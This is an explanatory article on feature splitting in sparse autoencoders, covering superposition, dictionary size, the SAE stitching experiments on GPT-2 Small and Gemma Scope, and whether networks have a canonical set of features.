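# Feature splitting, dictionary size and the question of a canonical feature set in sparse autoencoders

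## What would it mean for a network to have a canonical set of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property that the larger network represents, such as Arabic script or legal language. They call the list a dictionary and fix its length before training. A longer dictionary often has several narrow entries where a shorter one has a single broad entry, an effect called feature splitting. Researchers disagree about whether this means that a network has no single correct list of features, or only that the SAE distorts the list.

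SAEs are a tool for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a trained network back into algorithms that people can follow. This requires breaking the network into parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such parts "canonical" if they are unique, complete and atomic. What these conditions require depends on how networks store information.

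### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the old. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running total per token, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result, leaving out a normalisation step, as

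$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. In Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied, this vector has 512 entries.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, even though neurons look like the natural parts of a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single entries of the residual stream vector to be meaningful. An engineer could multiply the whole vector by an invertible matrix, build the inverse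 into the weights that read it, and get a model that behaves the same even though every entry has changed.

Researchers therefore look for directions that need not line up with any neuron. This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits into two parts. Decomposability means that independently understandable features are enough to describe the activations. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, so that features present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ produce the vector $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so the rule that determines whether a text counts as legal language can be arbitrarily complicated.

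The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept has such a direction, and the weak version is that some do. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong version, such as features that several interacting subspaces represent jointly, and treat linearity as a useful approximation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) turn the hypothesis into a formal postulate in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

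A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra features by using directions that are *almost* at right angles. The number of such directions that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Because they are not exactly at right angles, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. If each feature is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together and the network can filter out much of this interference. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 90% sparsity, it represented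 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose one on–off neuron has to help predict the next token in data with four mutually exclusive features. The loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two. Training thus favours a neuron with two meanings, even though the example contains no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves neurons out of its definition of superposition, which requires overlapping feature directions and a decoder that can read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

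### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to work the directions out from a large sample of activations. Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption openly: there are "ground truth" network features, and for each of them the dictionary should contain a close match. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector **x**, Leask and colleagues write them as

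$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a number, called an activation, for each dictionary entry, or latent. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations at or above zero, and on a given input most are exactly zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W^{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Here "feature" means something that the studied network itself represents, whereas a latent is part of the autoencoder. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which in effect assumes that latents correspond to the network's own features.

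Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises reconstructions that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the original SAEs penalise the L1 norm instead, which is the sum of the activations' absolute values. TopK SAEs have no such penalty; they keep only the *k* largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero.

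Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, and the training procedure does not determine it. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) includes an SAE with 16 million. The loss does not give an obvious size at which to stop either. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

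To find out whether two dictionaries have an entry in common, researchers usually compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites, whatever their lengths. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two latents with a high cosine similarity add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction. They do not necessarily fire on the same inputs, though Leask and colleagues found that for a pair of their SAEs, similarity in direction and similarity in activation were closely related once the cosine exceeded 0.5.

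### Unique, complete and atomic

"Feature" has no settled definition, which makes it harder to say when a list of features is correct. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, including "cat plus car", which seems wrong. Under the second, only properties that people understand are features, which excludes any that a network has discovered and people have not. They lean towards the third, under which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also presupposes that large networks settle on the same properties, which is close to the point in dispute.

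An invented example helps distinguish the three conditions of Leask and colleagues. Suppose a network reads weather reports and represents rain, fog and wind. It stores wind as a point on a plane, and the point's position gives the wind's direction and strength.

- The list "rain, north–south wind, east–west wind" is not **complete**, because fog is missing.
- The list "rain with fog, rain without fog, fog without rain, north–south wind, east–west wind" covers everything but is not **atomic**. Three of its entries break down into rain and fog.
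- The list "rain, fog, north–south wind, east–west wind" is complete, and nothing on it looks compound. But a list with northeast–southwest and northwest–southeast axes does the same job equally well, so neither list is **unique**.

SAEs rely on sparsity to break ties of the last kind. If nearly every wind in the reports blew from due north or due east, the first pair of axes would describe most reports with one active entry where the rotated pair needs two, and so would have a lower loss. The choice of axes would then depend on the reports as much as on the network. Some ties cannot be broken, because no method can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data, as Peng and colleagues note. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, the data are not guaranteed to identify a unique dictionary. Researchers can measure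 recovery of the true features in synthetic settings, where they know the dictionary that generated the data, but they have no such dictionary for a trained language model.

### Why dictionary size tests the idea

We have no known set of true features to compare a dictionary against, so the next best test is to change a setting that shouldn't matter and see whether the learned features change. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is "some idealized set of features" which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. On this view, a small dictionary summarizes the idealized set, covering the same ground with less specific features, and its exact size is not very important.

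The conjecture is testable. If the features are fixed facts about the network, a large enough dictionary should contain them all, and enlarging it further should not change the list. Extra latents would have nothing left to represent, so they would never activate or would duplicate existing entries. If the entries keep changing as researchers add latents, the list depends on something besides the network, whether the sparsity penalty, the training text or the dictionary size itself.

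Neither outcome would be fully decisive. A dictionary of a thousand latents cannot hold a hundred thousand features, so we should expect the latents to change as small dictionaries grow. If L0 also changes with dictionary size, comparisons across sizes can confuse the effects of the two. A list that stopped changing could still be an artefact, because SAEs of every size share the same objective and often the same training text. In a related test, Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their language model from different random seeds and matched latents between the two models' dictionaries. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They take this as evidence that the latents are more than by-products of dictionary learning, but they similarly acknowledge that the method might consistently produce them.

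### Three claims that people run together

"SAEs of different sizes give different lists" is an observation. At least three claims compete to explain it.

One claim is that the network has no canonical features, in which case no tool will find them. Its information might lie on curved surfaces that no finite list of directions captures well. Barez and colleagues also mention the argument that features might not exist as explicit objects and might instead emerge from the dynamics of the network's circuits. Another claim is that the network has canonical features but SAEs miss them. The SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, so if a compound latent lowers the loss, training will tend to produce one even where the network keeps the components separate. Peng and colleagues defend a third claim, that the network has canonical features and SAEs recover them if the researcher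 chooses the right dictionary size and sparsity.

If SAEs learn unstable feature lists at a handful of settings, the cause could be the settings, the SAE method, or the absence of a canonical list. Showing that the settings are at fault requires finding a range of them over which the lists agree. Distinguishing a flawed method from an absent list is harder. It requires either a test network with known features, where the SAE's mistakes are visible, or another method that finds a stable list where SAEs do not. Leask and colleagues limit the claim in their title to SAEs and write that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Bricken and colleagues likewise take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rival formal definition, of "fundamental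 representational units", and scores neurons and learned features by their fidelity and stability. Under that approach, candidates can be closer to or further from the ideal, so the question doesn't need a yes-or-no answer.

### Concepts in the text and variables in the network

It is also unclear whether the list should include every distinction present in the data or only those the network uses. Dogs can be divided into breeds, and each breed into puppies and adults. The activations may well carry enough information for an SAE to tell these cases apart, even if the network never computes anything with the difference. Bricken and colleagues point out that because an SAE trains on activations alone, its latents could in theory reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to the network's function.

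To address this, they looked at effects on the network's output, which play no part in SAE training. One of their latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, which shows that "Arabic script" is a good description of when it fires. When they set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the model, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Only this second result ties the latent to something the network uses.

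Shi and colleagues grade evidence on a similar scale, from a feature's presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. They stress that a feature can be easy to describe in words without the network using it. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which is a reason for caution about relying on descriptions. Causal tests also have limits. Other researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only or complete representation of refusal.

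The distinction matters for dictionary size because the concepts in text can be divided into narrower ones more or less indefinitely. A latent for one breed of dog can fire on exactly the sentences about that breed even if the network treats all dogs alike.

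## What happens to the latents when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same layer of their one-layer transformer. Their best-documented example is base64, a way of writing any computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together fire on roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

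One of the three latents fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would normally put two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that holds a single digit is rarely followed by another digit. Treating letters and digits differently therefore helps the network predict the next token, even when the string itself is random.

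The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row, so the researchers guessed that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text (ASCII). To check, they decoded the strings that activated each latent most. Four base64 characters encode three characters of text, and a string decodes properly only from the right starting point, so they picked the substrings that gave the most printable characters. The top examples for this latent contained stretches that decode to text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did. The result surprised Bricken and colleagues, because a researcher looking only for expected concepts would be unlikely to test for this one.

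Latents for mathematical writing split in a similar way. One latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes the model more likely to predict general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has a machine-learning version that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and other latents for abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and for gravitation and field theory ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). The narrower latents therefore differ both in where they fire and in which words they promote. Bricken and colleagues traced these families by linking latents with similar activations. They found that latents at one size "may both split and merge" to form the latents at the next, so the links do not form a tree.

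A broad latent in a small dictionary may combine several features that the network represents separately. Bricken and colleagues find that small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents are odd because the network could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, without using its MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent is replaced by many latents that fire on "P" in different contexts and support different predictions. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the network already represented "P" separately in each context, and that the small dictionary was too coarse to distinguish these cases.

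### Concepts that have no latent

Splitting is compatible with a small dictionary being a summary of a larger one, but larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones seem to leave out.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) saw both effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes, with directions near those of the San Francisco latents. The smallest dictionary has no corresponding latents, and even its nearest ones seem unrelated.

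Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get a latent of their own by giving the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token and had the model write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. An explanation that listed Feynman as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist would fail, but the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" would be barely enough to pass.

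They ran this test on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They also counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that occurred often in this text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

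The cut-off is roughly inversely proportional to the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

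If the rule extends to rarer concepts, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest dictionary in the study was far from covering all the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

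These gaps don't prove that the dictionary is incomplete, for two reasons. First, the SAEs were trained on text that closely resembled the model's own training text, so Templeton and colleagues cannot tell whether a latent is missing because the SAE rarely encountered the concept or because the model represents it weakly. Second, several latents can jointly represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a dictionary could specify New York City with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". If the network also builds the city out of such parts, a canonical list doesn't need a separate entry for it. A test of completeness therefore can't rely on counting concepts alone and has to check whether information is missing from the reconstruction.

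### Adding a latent from another dictionary

Leask and colleagues devised a test called SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. The name comes from model stitching, in which researchers join layers of one network to another to see how similar their representations are. Stitching is easier with SAEs than with networks when both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, because their decoder directions are then in the same space and no mapping between spaces is needed.

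A reconstruction is a sum of contributions, so a researcher can add one more latent simply by adding one more term:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + f\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $f$ is the latent's activation on this input, as computed by the larger SAE's encoder, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the latent's decoder direction. Each SAE also has a constant vector, and the stitched SAE uses an average of the two, weighted by the number of latents from each. This choice hardly matters for the GPT-2 SAEs, whose constant vectors have cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

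A little algebra shows why the change in error is informative. Write $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the part of the activation vector that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct, and suppose that $\mathbf{d}$ has length one. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

$$f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

If the smaller SAE misses the latent's contribution completely, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ equals $f$ and the error falls by $f^2$. If the smaller SAE already accounts for it, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is about zero and the error rises by $f^2$, because the reconstruction now contains the same contribution twice. The error does not change if the smaller SAE already supplies half of the contribution.

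The experiments used the eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. All reconstruct the residual stream at layer 8 and share a sparsity penalty and training text. As a check on another model, Leask and colleagues used two layer 12 SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2 2B.

### Novel latents and reconstruction latents

It would take far too long to try every combination of latents from two SAEs. Leask and colleagues therefore looked for a cheap way to predict which latents will help. For each latent in the larger SAE, they compute its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one and keep the highest value:

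$$s_j = \max_i \,\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{large}}, \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{small}}\right)$$

They call a latent novel if $s_j$ is below a threshold and a reconstruction latent if it is above. The threshold is 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

They set these numbers by looking at the results. For the smallest GPT-2 pair, they added each of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and compared the change in error with the latent's highest similarity. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier blog post about the work, give the counts:

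| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold identifies novel latents very well, since about 96% of them lower the error. It identifies reconstruction latents less well, since 32% of them lower the error too. This is not very surprising, because a latent with a cosine of 0.75 to its nearest match still has 44% of its squared length at right angles to that match, so it can add a good deal that the match lacks. Bussmann and Leask describe the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It is near the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it, and close to the cosine of a 45-degree angle.

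Both SAEs have a latent that fires on the word "with", and the two are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The larger SAE also has a latent for the phrase "make sure", which has no close match in the smaller one. Bussmann and Leask list its nearest neighbours there. One fires on "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.352), one on "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301), and one on "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.299). None of these is a latent for "make sure", but the novel latent is still related to them. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so it overlaps somewhat with all three.

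If the smaller SAE lacks this information, it should do especially badly when the phrase appears. Leask and colleagues measured the mean squared error of both SAEs on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires and on inputs where it does not:

| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs have higher error on inputs with "make sure" than on ordinary inputs. The smaller SAE has the higher error in both cases, as one would expect, but the gap between the two SAEs is about 60% larger when the phrase appears, at 0.774 compared with 0.478 on ordinary inputs.

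The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. This comparison involves some selection, because it uses only inputs on which the larger SAE has a specialised latent. That latent might give the larger SAE an advantage even if it were only a finer version of something in the smaller dictionary. Running the same comparison on reconstruction latents would show how much of the gap comes from specialisation alone.

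### Swapping groups of latents

Most reconstruction latents worsen the smaller SAE's reconstructions when added to it, because it already has similar latents. They have to replace existing latents instead. To decide which ones, Leask and colleagues draw a bipartite graph, with the smaller SAE's latents in one set and the larger SAE's latents in the other. A line connects a latent in one set to a latent in the other if their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold.

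The graph divides into separate connected groups. The simplest has one latent from each SAE. Ordinary splitting gives a group with one broad latent from the smaller SAE and several narrow ones from the larger. In each group, the researchers replace all the smaller SAE's latents with all the larger SAE's latents. Swapping whole groups avoids leaving in a broad latent that duplicates its narrower replacements.

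The days of the week illustrate splitting over a much larger jump in dictionary size. In a discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152. The direction of the broad latent is close to the average of the directions for the individual days. They also found latents that fire on several days, so even this family doesn't split perfectly into single days.

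To get from one SAE to the next, Leask and colleagues first add the novel latents one by one. This lowers the error and raises L0, because more latents are active on each input. They then swap the groups of reconstruction latents. This lowers L0 on average, because the sparsity penalty pushes the larger SAE to represent similar information with fewer active latents. They could move fairly smoothly from each SAE to the next across four doublings, from 768 latents to 12,288. The two Gemma Scope SAEs gave the same result with the lower threshold. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, describes the same two kinds of latent in SAEs for another model, Pythia-410M.

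The effect of swaps on the error is less clear. The main text of the 2025 paper says that both steps improve reconstruction on average, but its appendix says that swaps generally make the error worse, and the blog post says the same of most individual swaps. Adding all 657 novel latents lowers the error of the 768-latent SAE by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The 1,536-latent SAE has an error of 2.22, so if the sequence ends at that SAE, the swaps together must account for the remaining drop of about 0.23. Perhaps most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot, or perhaps some swaps help only after others have taken place. In either case, the reconstruction latents seem to contribute nearly half of the improvement in error over the whole sequence, as well as reducing the number of active latents.

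Bussmann and Leask also tried adding latents without swapping any. Starting with the 768-latent SAE, they went through the larger SAEs in order of size and added only latents whose cosine similarity to every latent collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder, because latents from many SAEs still overlap enough that the reconstruction overshoots when they fire together. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE, with about 40,000 latents, had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

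This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Frankenstein SAE uses more latents at once, which can lower any SAE's error. With 10,485 latents, it has an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for a slightly larger ordinary SAE. A commenter on the post advised the researchers to judge the trade-off between error and L0 rather than error alone. Bussmann replied that low L0 is mainly a proxy for interpretable latents, and that stitching leaves the latents as interpretable as they were. That may be right, but errors measured at such different L0s still aren't comparable.

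The same worry applies, less strongly, to the basic stitching test. Adding a novel latent raises L0, and a weaker sparsity penalty would also have lowered the smaller SAE's error by letting its existing latents fire more often. With that weaker penalty, the smaller dictionary might therefore have expressed some of the information that the novel latents add.

### How much of a larger dictionary is novel?

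When the dictionary grows from 768 to 1,536 latents, 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary (657) are novel. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of one-third for a doubling in dictionary size, which it credits to the stitching paper without showing a calculation.

The two figures probably describe different things. The original blog post's introduction gives the novel share as about 35% for larger SAEs in general, while its main text gives the count of 657 for the smallest pair of GPT-2 SAEs. "One-third" looks like the 35% rounded. The share may differ between pairs, and Leask and colleagues plot it separately for each combination of sizes. This is the most likely explanation, but it isn't established, because the post doesn't explain how the 35% was calculated.

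The word "only" in the later claim is also a bit misleading, because half of the latents in a doubled dictionary are extra. Even if every old latent survived unchanged, no more than about half could be novel. In the smallest pair, 879 reconstruction latents replace the original 768. If they represent the same features, they use 111 of the 768 extra latents, and the other 657 (86%) are novel. With the one-third figure, novel latents would still make up two-thirds of the extra ones. On either count, more of the added capacity goes to novel latents than to splitting old ones, at least over this range of sizes.

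Some latents would look novel even if the dictionary stayed the same size, because two SAEs never come out exactly alike. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The other 6% is a rough estimate of the novelty caused by differences in training alone. That is far below 43% or 35%, so dictionary size must account for most of the novelty.

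The exact share of novel latents depends on the definition. If every latent that lowers the error when added counted as novel, whatever its similarity, the share would be 909 of the 1,536, or 59%. A threshold of 0.4, as used for Gemma Scope, would give a smaller share than the 0.7 used for GPT-2. The "make sure" latent would be novel under any of these rules. Shares are hard to compare across models because a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma. The split into two kinds is a useful approximation, but the difference seems to be more a matter of degree.

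### Are small dictionaries incomplete?

The stitching results count against one half of the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues, that a small dictionary summarises the idealised set of features. If a small dictionary did only that, latents from a larger SAE should mostly duplicate what the smaller one already represents, and adding them should mostly raise the error. In the smallest pair of GPT-2 SAEs, most of them lower it. The results are compatible with the other half of the conjecture, that an unlimited dictionary would return the idealised set, because a small dictionary could miss features even if such a set exists.

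A researcher who studies a task with a small SAE may miss features crucial to it, as the workshop paper points out. Doubling the SAE's size once doesn't remove this risk, since stitching revealed novel latents at each of the four doublings. The missing London boroughs suggest that gaps remain even at 34 million latents, although Templeton and colleagues did not test whether the reconstruction lacked information about those boroughs.

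The evidence has gaps between these two scales. The largest GPT-2 SAE has 98,304 latents, and the largest for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 340 times as many. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Both models are small by current standards, and all the SAEs come from the residual stream at a single layer of each model. The share of novel latents might or might not shrink at larger sizes. If it does, the dictionary would be approaching a complete list.

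Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether two latents mean the same thing. When the cosine between their directions is above 0.5, it is closely linked to how similarly they fire, but the clearest novel latents fall below that. Some of them may fire on much the same inputs as a latent in the smaller SAE despite pointing in a different direction.

A lower reconstruction error does not show that the network uses the information. Leask and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it does. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from setting the activations to zero. The 768-latent SAE recovered 91.5% of the performance lost by zeroing, the 1,536-latent SAE 94.2%, and the largest 98.0%. So larger dictionaries capture more of what the model relies on. But these figures are for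 whole dictionaries, and the gain could come from novel latents or from more accurate versions of old ones. A direct test would add only the novel latents and measure how much the model's predictions improve.

### Latents with several matches

Leask and colleagues found latents in the larger SAE that are close to more than one latent in the smaller SAE. If latents only split, a broad latent could connect to many narrow ones in the bipartite graph, but each narrow latent would connect only to the broad one it split from. The finding fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier observation that latents merge as well as split.

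When one latent in a larger SAE matches two in a smaller one, one possible explanation is that the larger SAE has combined them. Suppose a small dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", with directions at right angles, and a larger one has a latent for "blue square" whose direction lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each of the originals is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, just enough to count as a match for both. The new latent is narrower than either, as in splitting, but it adds no information that the small dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues interpret double matches as a sign of this kind of feature composition. To look for the components directly, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first.

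A latent in the larger SAE can match two latents in the smaller one without being a composition of them. If those two have a cosine similarity of 0.6, for example, a latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. It could represent an intermediate concept that is no more compound than either of theirs. Leask and colleagues allow for this and describe such latents as an interpolation or a composition.

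The 0.7 rule can also count a latent as novel when all of its parts are already in the smaller dictionary. A latent that combines three unrelated latents in equal parts, for example, has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with each of them. If the smaller SAE reconstructs those parts well, adding the combination should raise the error, but only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised it. Three-way combinations therefore can't explain most of the novelty in the smallest pair, though they could account for some of it in larger dictionaries, which can hold more combinations.

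## Why does training for sparsity favour narrower latents?

A latent for "blue square" adds nothing to a dictionary that already has latents for "blue" and "square". Training can still produce one, because using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. If many of the narrow latents in a large dictionary arise this way, they reflect the loss function more than the network.

### Two readings of a split latent

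Larger dictionaries replace the latent for "the" in mathematical prose with narrower latents for separate subjects. On one reading, these narrower latents are the network's own features. The network would have one direction for "the" in algebra and a nearby direction for "the" in field theory. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent both separately, so it has a single latent near their average. This reading fits the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues about an idealised set of features.

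Demian Till argued in 2024 for the opposite reading, in which the network has one feature for the word "the" and another for each subject, and the SAE merges them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, summarises Till as arguing that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

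Both readings predict that split latents will point in similar directions, so similarity can't distinguish them. If "the", "algebra" and "field theory" are three features with directions at right angles, a latent that merges "the" with "algebra" in equal parts and one that merges "the" with "field theory" in equal parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain "the". Separate features that lie close together could easily have the same cosine similarity. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, so a high average could mean either that the SAE has merged features or that the network's features are close together to begin with.

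### What a combined latent saves

Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive to merge features using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents, and each coloured shape activates two of them. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine latents, and each coloured shape activates only one. The larger dictionary describes the same inputs more sparsely, even though the network has only six features.

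The number of combinations grows quickly. With four attributes of ten values each, one latent per value takes 40 latents and one latent per full combination takes 10,000. There are also compromises, such as one latent for each pair of values from the first two attributes and one for each pair from the last two:

| Each latent stands for | Latents needed | Active per input | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
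| One value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Two values | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Four values | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

An L1 penalty depends on the values in the last column, which assume that every feature has strength 1, that the feature directions are at right angles to each other, and that every decoder direction has length 1. SAEs with an L1 penalty need some limit on the length of their decoder directions. Otherwise they could lower the penalty by shrinking all their activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

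When separate latents for "blue" and "square" each fire at 1, their activations total 2. The sum of their two directions has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so a single latent that points along the sum reproduces it exactly with an activation of 1.41. Merging the latents therefore lowers the penalty by 0.59, or 29%. Leask and colleagues note that this incentive exists even if the two features are statistically independent, so that blue things are no more likely to be square than other things are. A stronger association would make the reduction more frequent.

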